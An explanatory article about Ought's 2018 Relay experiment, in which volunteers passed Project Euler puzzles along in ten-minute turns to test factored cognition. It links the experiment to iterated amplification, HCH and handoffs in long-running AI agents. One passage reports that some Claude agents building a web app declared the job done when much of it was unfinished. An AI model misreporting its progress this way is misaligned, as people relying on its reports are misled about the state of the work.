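# Ought's "Solving Math Problems by Relay" experiment and what it showed about factored cognition

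## The idea being tested: can hard thinking be split into small, separate pieces?

In the autumn of 2018, Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, ran a group problem-solving experiment called Relay to explore factored cognition. Factored cognition means doing a complex thinking task by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces, each handled by someone who need not know the whole. As a stand-in for hard thinking in general, Ought used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematical insight and a working computer program. Volunteer programmers worked on the puzzles in sequence. Each player had ten minutes on a puzzle and could build only on the notes and code that earlier players had left. The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started.

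Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford University's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to find ways to use machine learning to help people deliberate. Open Philanthropy recommended a $525,000 grant in May 2018 because it considered research on deliberation and "amplification", a training idea explained below, important for AI safety and neglected (*Ought — General Support (2018)*). Paul Christiano, the researcher behind amplification, also donated and sat on Ought's board with Owain Evans, who later co-wrote the account of Relay. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected to do very little for the next few years.

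### Factored cognition

Organisations divide up mental work all the time, but team members usually know what the team is working on. Factored cognition instead relies on self-contained sub-tasks, each of which a person can do without knowing the larger task it belongs to.

A puzzle about prime numbers might require checking millions of candidates. A player who sees that the program needs a fast primality test can request a function that takes a whole number and returns "true" if it is prime and "false" if it is not. Another programmer can write that function in ten minutes, using any of several textbook methods, without seeing the puzzle, and the first player can use it without knowing how it works. But nobody can answer a request like "Decide whether our current approach is worth continuing" without understanding the puzzle and what the others have already tried.

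Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the project, takes the idea much further in a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose this person could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes of subjective time but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy would also have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The project's question was what such an arrangement could do and which tasks, if any, would be beyond it.

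In a May 2018 talk (transcript in Ought 2018), Stuhlmüller discussed tasks that would likely be hard to split up, such as solving a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader normally reaches that problem after weeks of easier exercises, which build up the concepts and habits needed to solve it. People who each spend only 15 minutes don't have time to learn this way, so someone would have to put all of that gradual learning into writing. The planned tests included tricky mathematics and programming puzzles for a similar reason, since people often give up on one and then see the answer in the shower the next morning.

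According to the talk, if people who pass questions and answers to one another fail at a problem, they lacked a way to come up with the right procedure through short pieces of work. They could still have carried out that procedure, because they can run any algorithm by following the rules of a programming language one step at a time.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

Interest in this unusual way of working comes from a difficulty in training AI. Developers need a way to score a system's output. They can score a game of Go by its rules, and they can have a person check the labels on a photograph. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification for tasks where neither option works. One of their examples is designing a transit system, where no one person can understand enough of the problem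 to judge a plan well and the results take years to arrive. Iterated amplification builds the training signal from answers to easier questions.

1. A person, H, answers questions with the help of an AI assistant, X. At first X replies at random, so H handles simple questions alone and X learns to copy those answers.
2. H takes a slightly harder question, breaks it into sub-questions, gives each one to a copy of X, and combines the replies. The notation Amplify(H, X) stands for this group of H and several copies of X.
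3. Developers train X to produce by itself the answers that the group produced.
4. The improved X replaces the old one, which makes the group stronger, and the cycle starts again.

Each round trains a new model Xₙ₊₁ to imitate Amplify(H, Xₙ). To compare two designs for the transit system, H might ask separately about their usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and each of those splits further.

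The scheme depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that the improvement can be small, since X can still learn from a group of ten copies that does only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, as the players did in Relay. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for a general audience, explains that people must be able to name the smaller components of any piece of a task they are given. They must also be able to do the smallest pieces themselves, such as saying whether one line in a computer's log file looks suspicious.

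The experiments in the 2018 paper did not test that requirement. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 63 times. This problem is easy to split, because applying the shuffle 40 times is the same as applying it 20 times and then 20 times more. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of a human, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Experiments with human participants, like Ought's, were the obvious way to find out, and Relay was already under way when the paper appeared in October 2018.

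Christiano had earlier described an idealised version of the same process, called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a machine that answers questions exactly as that person would if they had the machine to consult. The person is in effect asking a copy of themselves, who can ask further copies, and so on without end. This forms a tree of people, or imitations of people, who each think briefly and pass on sub-questions. Such trees grow quickly. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the tree stops three levels below the top, it contains 1,111 people, who together work about 185 hours if each spends ten minutes. Iterated amplification is a way to approximate the answers of a very large tree without running it, because each successful round of training in effect adds another level. Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment",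 but left open whether versions that people could build would be as capable as the AI inside them.

Both ideas need work that divides into short pieces, mainly because examples of long work are hard to collect. A model that imitates people needs many examples of people at work. Ten-minute examples are easy to collect, but at 2,000 working hours a year, one ten-year example takes as much labour as 120,000 ten-minute ones, and the developer has to wait a decade for it. The talk that Ought published gives another reason. When each person sees a question only briefly and in isolation, nobody can build up hidden understanding over time. People have to write down whatever they pass on to the next person, which lets a machine learn from it.

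### What the hypothesis claims

The factored cognition hypothesis is about how capable a system built this way could be. Whether the system would stay aligned, meaning it keeps working towards what its users want, is a separate question. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) lists conditions for both. Alignment requires that training a new model doesn't introduce aims the group lacked, and that putting copies together in a group doesn't introduce any either. Capability requires that at least some people can reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating to assistants about as intelligent as themselves, given enough time and memory. Cotra wrote that Ought was gathering evidence on both whether groups stay aligned and how much they can do. Relay bears only on how much they can do, since a correct answer to a Project Euler puzzle is no evidence about anyone's aims.

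Capability still matters for safety because if splitting up the work made an AI system much weaker than its rivals, developers would have a strong incentive to train their systems in another way, which might give less assurance about the systems' aims. Stuhlmüller nonetheless added a note to the transcript Ought published, saying that factored cognition is a research question and not an approach to alignment on its own.

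Ought stated the hypothesis in two ways. An earlier version on its website claims that people can break any cognitive task down into sub-tasks that a human can solve in ten minutes. In its 2020 account of Relay, Ought gives a version that it acknowledges is looser. It asks whether people can solve complex cognitive tasks by recursively splitting them into self-contained sub-tasks that are easier than the original.

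The earlier version is far easier to refute. It covers every cognitive task and sets a time limit, so a single task that nobody could ever divide into ten-minute pieces would disprove it. The 2020 version sets no time limit and does not say how many complex tasks must be divisible, so a supporter can dismiss almost any particular failure. Even the earlier version is hard to test, because it claims that a suitable division exists, and a team that gets stuck on a puzzle has shown only that it did not find one. Neither version limits the number of pieces, so slow progress alone does not contradict either.

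### From a game to an experiment

The format came from Buck Shlegeris, who later co-authored the 2018 paper on amplification. In November 2017, after reading Christiano's writing on the subject, he proposed a game called "relay programming". The organiser emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with the email that the second player should receive. New players continue this way until someone solves the problem.

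Shlegeris's example was Project Euler problem 62. The digits of 41063625 (345 cubed) can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56623104 (384 cubed) and 66430125 (405 cubed). The task is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. Shlegeris did not expect to get far with it in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours.

In the proposed strategy, players would keep a stack of pending tasks at the top of the email, and each player would take the next one. If the first player saw three possible approaches, the stack might begin with three requests, each to investigate one approach and summarise how promising it is. The next request would be to read the summaries and pursue the best approach, with instructions for what to do if it failed. Other players might spend their whole turn condensing earlier players' memos. For problem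 62, a good entry in the stack would be "write a function that puts a number's digits in ascending order", because two numbers are rearrangements of each other exactly when their sorted digits match. Any programmer could do that without seeing the puzzle, but most of the puzzle is noticing that sorting helps, which someone has to do before writing that entry.

Shlegeris left open how much splitting work into turns would slow people down, and how the slowdown would depend on the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible, and two-week turns much easier. The slowdown would also depend on the task. Shlegeris guessed that building the visible part of an app, where the steps come in an obvious order, would take less than twice as long as usual. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools seemed hopeless in ten-minute turns, however many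 copies of Shlegeris took part, although Shlegeris would be slow at that task under any rules.

Ought had little experimental evidence of its own when it took up the idea. In July 2018 it reported that it had built two software prototypes for splitting up questions but had tried them only informally, with one user at a time. Relay was a quick way to involve many people. Ought's December update described it as a short, exploratory project meant to show what strategies people come up with when they don't have to follow a structure of questions and sub-questions. Relay limited players' time but otherwise let them choose how to work, while Mosaic, Ought's other web app, required that structure. The update said that both sets of experiments were meant to improve Ought's methods and build intuition, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

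Ben Goldhaber built the Relay software and ran the games from September to November 2018. Writing up an exploratory project was not a priority, and he and Evans did not publish their account on the forum LessWrong until 17 July 2020.

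## How the relay worked and how many problems it solved

Each Relay player opened a puzzle from a web dashboard and had ten minutes to work on it, using a shared Google Doc for notes and a code editor. When the time ran out, the next player, who had not seen any of the earlier work, took over the same document and code. The sequence of turns on one puzzle, called a chain, ended when Project Euler accepted an answer. Each puzzle has a single correct answer, and the site gives no partial credit.

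Every player could read the whole puzzle, so only the ten-minute limit gave them a reason to work on self-contained sub-tasks. A player who spends eight minutes reading the puzzle and the notes has two minutes left, which may be enough for a small sub-task that an earlier player has already spelled out.

### A chain that succeeded: Prize Strings

The shortest successful chain solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns. In the puzzle, a school gives a prize to every child who is late no more than once and never absent three days in a row. Each child's record is a string of letters, with O for on time, L for late and A for absent. Of the 81 possible strings for four days, 43 win the prize. The task is to find how many win over 30 days.

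There are 3³⁰ possible strings for 30 days, or about 206 trillion. A program that checked a billion of them every second would need more than two days. Stephan Brumme's *Problem 191* (2017), a hobbyist's online solution, takes less than a hundredth of a second because it never lists the strings. What may happen next depends only on whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row the child has just missed (none, one or two), so there are only six situations to track.

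The number of strings in each situation follows from the previous day's numbers. A day on time resets the run of absences to zero. An absence lengthens the run by one, and a child who has just missed two days cannot miss a third. A late day also resets the run, but it moves the child from "never late" to "late once", and a child who has been late once cannot be late again. The first four days look like this:

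| Day | Never late, run of 0 | Never late, run of 1 | Never late, run of 2 | Late once, run of 0 | Late once, run of 1 | Late once, run of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 19 | 8 | 3 | 43 |

The total for day 4 matches the 43 given in the puzzle, and another 26 rows give the answer.

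This puzzle suits short turns because a newcomer can read it in a minute or two and the main idea fits in one line of notes ("track lateness and the current run of absences"). The next player can write the program and check it against the four-day case. But a puzzle this small is a weak test of factored cognition, because each of the three players had time to understand all of it.

The chain took 30 minutes, and Ought estimated that one person working alone would need 27. That estimate seems low for anyone without practice. According to the blog post *Project Euler problem 191*, people who have solved many similar puzzles can probably do this one in under an hour, while others should expect to spend an afternoon or two.

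### The totals

By Ought's final count, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. More than five people worked on 25 of the puzzles. At ten minutes a turn, 48 hours comes to 288 turns, or about 2.8 per player and 7.2 per puzzle. A slightly earlier count, which Ought published in December 2018, supports this estimate. It lists 98 registered users, 40 puzzles, four solutions and 281 attempts totalling about 47 hours.

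The players therefore put in 12 hours of work for every puzzle they solved, although one person would need an estimated 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle in the set. That comparison includes many chains that barely got going, however. Ought published timings for ten of the puzzles, which allow a closer look:

| Puzzles | Time spent in the relay | Estimated solo time | Relay time divided by solo time |
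|---|---|---|---|
| 4 solved | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| 6 unsolved | 1,230 minutes | 255 minutes | 4.8 |
| All 10 | 1,470 minutes | 396 minutes | 3.7 |

The four successful chains had three, four, seven and ten turns. Together they took about 1.7 times as long as Ought thought one person would need, or about 1.8 times as long if Prize Strings is excluded. The slowdown was much greater in Ought's other app, Mosaic, where participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Reading comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours there.

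The six unsolved puzzles had taken nearly five times their estimated solo time when work on them stopped. A third of that time went into a single chain of 41 turns on a puzzle called Pandigital, which had a bug in its code. No chain longer than ten turns succeeded.

The ten puzzles account for about half of the 48 hours. The other 30 shared the remaining 1,410 minutes, an average of 47 minutes each, or fewer than five turns. Two of the successful chains had fewer than six turns, so at least 17 of the 25 chains with more than five people must be among these 30 puzzles. If every person took one turn, those 17 chains used at least 102 of the 141 available turns, leaving the other 13 puzzles with an average of three turns each at most. If a relay takes 1.7 times as long as one person, a puzzle that takes one person 35 minutes needs about six turns, and a 90-minute puzzle needs about 15. The players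 therefore hardly tried many of the 36 puzzles they failed to solve, and "four out of 40" makes the method look worse than the evidence warrants.

### Two near misses

Two of the unsolved puzzles came close to joining the four successes. One was Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009), about a jagged curve whose height at a point x is

y = s(x) + s(2x)/2 + s(4x)/4 + s(8x)/8 + …

where s(x) is the distance from x to the nearest whole number. Each new term adds a zigzag half as tall and twice as fine as the last. The task is to find the area that lies both under this curve and inside a circle of radius ¼ centred at (¼, ½), to eight decimal places.

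After 13 turns, the players' answer was wrong by 0.00000001, one unit in the last required digit, so their method was almost certainly sound. To compute the area, a program has to cut off the infinite sum, find where the curve enters the circle and add up many thin strips between the two, and each of these steps is an approximation. Stopping after ten terms, for example, can make the curve up to 0.00065 too low at some points, while 30 terms keep the error below a billionth. Another player could have rerun the program with more terms and thinner strips until the eighth digit stopped changing, which requires very little understanding of the geometry. If an approximation caused the error, one more turn might have produced a fifth success.

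Seven people worked on the other near miss, Project Euler's *Empty Chairs* (2014). Knights enter a room one at a time and choose seats at random around a table, always leaving at least one empty chair between neighbours. The task is to find the expected fraction of chairs left empty when no more knights can sit down, for a table with 10¹⁸ chairs, to 14 decimal places. The expected fraction is ½ for four chairs and 5/9 for six.

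Simulating random knights would give the first few decimals but nowhere near 14. An exact method starts from a row of m chairs that are all still free to use. The first knight to sit there splits the row into two shorter ones, so the expected number of knights who fit, K(m), depends only on the results for shorter rows:

K(m) = 1 + (2/m) × [K(0) + K(1) + … + K(m − 2)], with K(0) = 0 and K(1) = 1.

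At a round table with N chairs, the first knight uses one chair and rules out the two beside it, which leaves a row of N − 3 chairs. For six chairs, K(3) is 5/3, so on average 8/3 knights sit down and 5/9 of the chairs stay empty, as the puzzle states.

Working up to 10¹⁸ chairs this way would take a computer more than 30 years at a billion steps a second. But the fraction settles quickly. It is 0.56667 for eight chairs and 0.56762 for ten, and the first 14 decimals stop changing before the table reaches 30 chairs. A player could delegate programming K(m) as a self-contained sub-task. But guessing that a small table gives the same answer as an enormous one takes someone who understands the puzzle, or who happens to print and look at the results for small tables.

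### Limits of the numbers

The biggest gap in the design is that Ought had no control group of similar volunteers solving the same puzzles alone. Every comparison with solo work therefore relies on Ought's estimates, and it did not explain how it made them. Five of the six unsolved puzzles in the timed group have the same estimate, 35 minutes, which looks more like a default than a judgement about each puzzle.

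Project Euler publishes how many members have solved each puzzle, which offers a rough check on difficulty. Among the five puzzles with the 35-minute estimate, these counts differ about threefold. The relay players succeeded on the more popular puzzles. The four they solved were Counting Summations, which 35,221 members had solved by November 2026, Reversible Numbers (20,107), Palindromic Sums (16,731) and Prize Strings (8,807). Of the unsolved puzzles that Ought named, Pandigital, which the site lists as Step Numbers, had the highest count, at 4,485.

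Age explains only part of this difference, since older puzzles have had longer to attract solvers. Project Euler published Prize Strings in April 2008, about five weeks before Prime Triplets, which the relay did not solve, yet two and a half times as many members have solved Prize Strings. The unsolved puzzles were therefore probably harder than the solved ones by more than the estimates suggest. If so, the ratio of 4.8 exaggerates how much the relay slowed people down.

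The experiment had too few late turns to show whether long chains work. Every chain longer than ten turns failed, but a chain stops as soon as it succeeds, so successful chains tend to be short even if later turns are just as useful as earlier ones. The six unsolved chains with published timings had 123 turns between them, of which at least 63 came after a chain's tenth. The first ten turns of all 40 chains add up to at most 225 turns, and these produced the four successes, a rate of about 1.8% per turn. If later turns had succeeded at the same rate, there would still have been about a one in three chance of seeing no success in 63 of them. This calculation treats all puzzles as equally hard, but hard puzzles tend to produce longer chains, which makes a run of late failures even less surprising.

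The same selection affects the 1.7 ratio in the opposite direction. The ratio measures speed only for chains that reached an answer and leaves out those that spent more time and never did, so it is a poor guide to how long a new puzzle would take.

Finally, the volunteers had little chance to become good at working this way. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they learned to make a small contribution and leave the puzzle in better shape for the next player, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Players averaged 2.8 turns each, so many would have stopped at about the point where they were learning this. Their skill at Project Euler puzzles also varied widely, and some could not have solved these puzzles even alone with unlimited time. Without solo results, Ought could not distinguish failures caused by lack of skill from failures caused by splitting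 up the work. By December 2018, it had started running Relay with fixed teams to address these problems.

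## Why chains stalled: reading time, notes and undetected bugs

Anything a relay player worked out was lost unless they recorded it in the notes or the code. One participant later compared the game to returning to a personal project after a break. Without a record of what they had tried and what to do next, they had to work it out again, and in the relay they had only ten minutes.

### Reading time

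The participant could follow some puzzles quickly. For others, they found a ten-page Google Doc that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole turn, leaving no time even to summarise them. At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, ten pages take twelve and a half minutes to read, and mathematics takes longer than ordinary prose.

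Shlegeris had left open how much the length of a turn matters. A simple model, with made-up numbers for illustration, gives some idea:

useful time = length of turn − reading time − note-writing time

If reading takes 3 minutes and writing notes takes 1.5, a ten-minute turn leaves 5.5 minutes (55%) to work on the problem, while a thirty-minute turn leaves 25.5 (85%).

Longer notes make this worse. Suppose reading takes half a minute longer with each turn. The second player then has 5 useful minutes, the eleventh has half a minute, and the twelfth has none. The chain gets 33 minutes of useful work in total, however many people join. Thirty-minute turns would produce more notes, so suppose reading time grows three times as fast, by 1.5 minutes a turn. That chain has 17 useful turns and gets almost 230 minutes of useful work, about seven times as much.

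Not all real chains stalled this way. The players on A Scoop of Blancmange were within one digit of the answer after 13 turns, so notes do not have to become unmanageable.

AI developers face a similar problem. A language model reads far faster than a person but can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so developers often run long jobs as a series of sessions. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift.

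A full context window can also make a model less accurate. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in a row and scored only the last one. All the open-weight models they tested (models anyone can download) did worse after working through other problems, while leading commercial models were less affected. A fresh start can therefore help an AI model, although it mostly hindered relay players.

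A fixed-length handoff can keep reading time from growing. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues trained a small model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). After each chunk, the software keeps little more than the problem and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues from there. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never has to read more than a fixed amount. Because training rewards correct final answers, the model learns to end each chunk with what it will need next, which relay players had far less practice doing. The model did at least as well as a version that could see all 24,000 tokens.

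Developers also drop fresh starts when they no longer need them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as its context filled up, so its software cleared the context and started a new agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session, with automatic summaries of older text. Opus 4.6 then built a music production program in a session that included more than two hours of coherent work, without having to work on one feature at a time as earlier models had. Ought could not lengthen its turns in the same way, because it wanted to know what people could do in short ones.

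### Notes and next steps

Relay players found their own ways to reduce reading. In early rounds, they began labeling their contributions with square brackets and striking through text so that later players could see what to skip. Some players on the puzzle Prime Triples Geometric Sequence spent their turns cleaning up the notes and writing out next steps.

A commenter on the LessWrong write-up suggested that every few turns, one player should only reorganise the notes. The commenter thought this player should know their role in advance, because someone who tries to make progress, gets frustrated and only then starts tidying has already lost time. The participant replied that players had come up with the same strategy and written it into at least one document.

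In the model above, reserving some turns for shortening the notes could help a lot. Suppose every fifth player cuts the notes back to a three-minute read. That player needs five minutes to read them and has five left to rewrite them. The other four players have 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 useful minutes, so 19 of every 50 minutes go into solving the puzzle, and the chain can continue this way indefinitely. But this works only if a summary that takes three minutes to read can hold everything the next player needs.

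Tidy notes may still leave the next player without a clear task. The participant made the most progress when the notes named a step, such as the fast primality test described earlier, that did not require understanding the whole puzzle. Such steps were not always available. To find a bug, for example, a player often had to understand both the puzzle and the code.

After watching the games, Goldhaber concluded that the software should let players hide detail, as in an outline with collapsible bullet points, so that the next player sees only what they need. Another lesson was to decide first what each piece of work must return. For Empty Chairs, a request for "a function that takes the length of a row and returns the expected number of knights" makes clear when the job is done, unlike "look into small tables."

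Developers of AI agents, language models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a task, have adopted similar rules. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes software that turns a request into an ordered list of sub-tasks, each of which returns a compact answer. Each sub-task must still serve the original request, which the software keeps on record, so the sub-tasks are not fully self-contained.

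Anthropic developed its rules after Claude agents failed to build a complete web app over many sessions. Agents often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the undocumented code was for. Relay players had similarly started out trying to get as far as possible in one turn. Some later agents saw that a lot of the app was finished and declared the job done. Relay players could not make that mistake, because Project Euler checks the final answer.

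In Anthropic's solution, the first session starts a progress log and lists everything the app must do. For a copy of the company's own chat website, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Later sessions take one feature at a time, leave the code in working order and update the log. Unlike in the relay, the first session divides up the whole job before any building starts. Listing the features of a familiar kind of app is much easier than listing the steps to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

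Developers still have to decide how much history to keep. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends recording failed approaches and why they failed, since later sessions will otherwise try them again. So the relay's long lists of failed attempts had some value, but a sentence or two for each would usually be enough.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much notes help AI agents continue each other's work. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 real software problems. A second agent took over the unfinished code, with or without a record of the first agent's work. The table gives the results for two of the three models that took over. A step is one action by the agent or one response from a tool.

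| What the second agent received | Median steps (Qwen) | Solved (Qwen) | Median steps (Devstral) | Solved (Devstral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 | 46.4% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Code and full log | 41 | 52.5% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Code and summary | 53 | 51.4% | 123 | 43.6% |
| Code and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% | 125 | 44.8% |

Notes saved a lot of work but had a smaller effect on the success rate, and for Qwen the gains from notes were too small to rule out chance. The success rates also make takeovers look easier than they are, because in 61 of the 181 cases the code was already correct and the second agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that still needed finishing, agents with only the code succeeded 14–24% of the time, depending on the model. The best kind of handoff for each model raised this to 24–28%.

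The full log saved the most steps, but it would have been useless to a person with a ten-minute turn. The agent's starting text had a median length of 87,000 characters when it included the log, and a person would need about an hour to read that much. Each run also had only one handoff, so the experiment does not show what happens when notes build up over dozens of turns.

Anthropic has since automated something close to the commenter's proposal. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agents' stored notes. The announcement reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by one customer, the legal AI company Harvey, but gives no details of the tests.

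### The bug in Pandigital Step Numbers

The longest chain failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code. Its problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ in which neighbouring digits always differ by exactly one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The number 45656 meets the first condition but not the second.

A program can count these numbers without listing them, much as in Prize Strings. It builds them one digit at a time, tracking only the last digit and a bitmask, a row of ten true-or-false entries showing which digits have appeared. After 45656, the entries for 4, 5 and 6 are true and the other seven are false. A number qualifies if all ten entries are true.

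According to Ought's write-up, the faulty line set the entry for a number's first digit to false. The program would therefore count a number only if its first digit appeared again later.

The smallest possible case, which a player could have tested in about a minute, exposes the mistake. A ten-digit number that contains all ten digits uses each one exactly once, so its digits must run straight up or straight down. Running up gives 0123456789, which is not a ten-digit number because it starts with zero, so the only solution is 9876543210. Its first digit, 9, never appears again, so the faulty program would find no ten-digit solutions instead of one.

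With longer numbers the mistake is harder to see. There are three solutions with eleven digits: 10123456789, 89876543210 and 98765432101. The faulty program would find the first two, because it misses only numbers that start with 9 and contain no other 9. A number that starts with any digit from 1 to 8 has to reach both 0 and 9, so it must pass through its first digit again. The program would therefore count correctly for eight of the nine possible starting digits, and its total could easily look plausible.

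The Prize Strings puzzle gives the answer for four days, so players could check their program against it. Pandigital Step Numbers has no such example, so a player would have had to think of one. "Check that the program finds exactly one solution with ten digits" would have been a good self-contained sub-task. Without it, each new player had to understand a large, complicated program and find the bug within ten minutes. None of them did, and the bug was still there at the end of the 41-player chain.

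The chain was long partly because of the bug, since a correct program would have ended it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, whose repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Tests were central to a much larger project with AI agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Each session started with no memory and relied on progress files. Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests, because an agent with poor tests will solve the wrong problem. Relay players learned only whether their final answer was right, while these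 agents could see which of many separate tests still failed.

When the agents tried to compile Linux, they ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the result failed, the agents could narrow the search for the faulty file by giving GCC more of them. This let the agents divide up much of the search for bugs, but it required a reliable compiler for comparison, while relay players had only small cases they could work out by hand.

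Even good tests missed some bugs. New features and fixes often broke parts of Carlini's compiler that had worked before. Mishra-Sharma found that an agent writing cosmology software had for a while tested it at only one combination of settings, and so missed bugs.

### Errors over many steps

Longer chains have more steps at which someone can make a mistake. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability p, and nobody fixes earlier mistakes, the chance that every step is correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 86% for three steps, 60% for ten and 12% for 41.

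This is too pessimistic for a team that checks its work. If players caught and fixed nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate would fall to 0.5%, and all 41 steps would be correct 81% of the time. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that go badly wrong, and it rarely recovers from them.

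Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far checking every step can reduce errors. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

1. For each move, the system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for the next move and the resulting position of the disks. The model saw only the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position.
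2. The system collected several independent answers and accepted the first one to lead every other answer by three votes.
3. It threw out badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning.
4. The accepted position became the starting point for the next move.

The system made every move correctly. Without voting, an error rate of one in a thousand would have made this practically impossible. With voting, if an answer is wrong with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins by k votes with probability

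1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

For p = 0.001 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being correct.

The same rule would raise the chance of 41 correct relay steps from 12% to 99%, but would take about 137 turns. It also needs answers that can be compared. Correct answers about the next disk are identical, but two programmers almost never write the same notes and code. Voting also fails when people tend to make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this even with their simple steps, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

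The biggest difference from the relay is that Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, because they wanted to test only whether models could carry out a plan. The relay was meant to explore whether people could find a plan through short pieces of work. Voting and tests can remove mistakes in carrying out a plan, such as the Pandigital bug, but they do not help a team that has no plan.

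Finding a good plan is still a major difficulty for AI agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that failures most often began with errors of reasoning and planning. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to address this by having agents propose ways to split a task and vote on them. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, a task with well-known ways to split it. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough steps, or can be divided only in ways that would take too much computation to find.

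## The dispute over what the result means for factored cognition

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that, with inexperienced players, Relay is probably a less efficient way to solve Project Euler puzzles than working alone. They wrote "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison with solo work, and they thought players might improve as they learned to split up problems and coordinate. When a LessWrong reader asked what the outcome meant for factored cognition, Goldhaber answered that it had not been very informative, because the groups' difficulty with the puzzles could have come from the choice of puzzles, the mix of people or the software. If the groups had found the puzzles easy, Ought might have held competitions between teams to find the best strategies.

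### The argument from companies

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a much broader conclusion from the result. In a deliberately one-sided LessWrong post, which he said did not express his considered view, he argued that Relay confirmed that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive problems, something he said people who have worked at a company of more than a dozen already know. He compared HCH, the idealised tree of people, to an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote that most real bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but that bureaucracies still work badly because good coordination is scarce.

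Several of Wentworth's examples involve two people who each have half the necessary knowledge. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows the law to produce a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. Businesses would profit from a general method for closing this gap, and he takes their failure to find one as strong evidence that the problem is hard.

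Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on production lines, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about real-world problems. He objects to relying on division for everything. A plan to make advanced AI safe through factored cognition would have to split every part of that problem, and one part that people cannot split might ruin the plan.

Examples of successful division of labour therefore do not refute Wentworth's argument. One commenter pointed out that nearly all Y Combinator start-ups that sold or went public for over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that valuable companies hire more people, and that 100 people can in principle match one person by letting a single member do the whole job. Factored cognition depends on whether they can still match that person when each member does only a small piece of the work.

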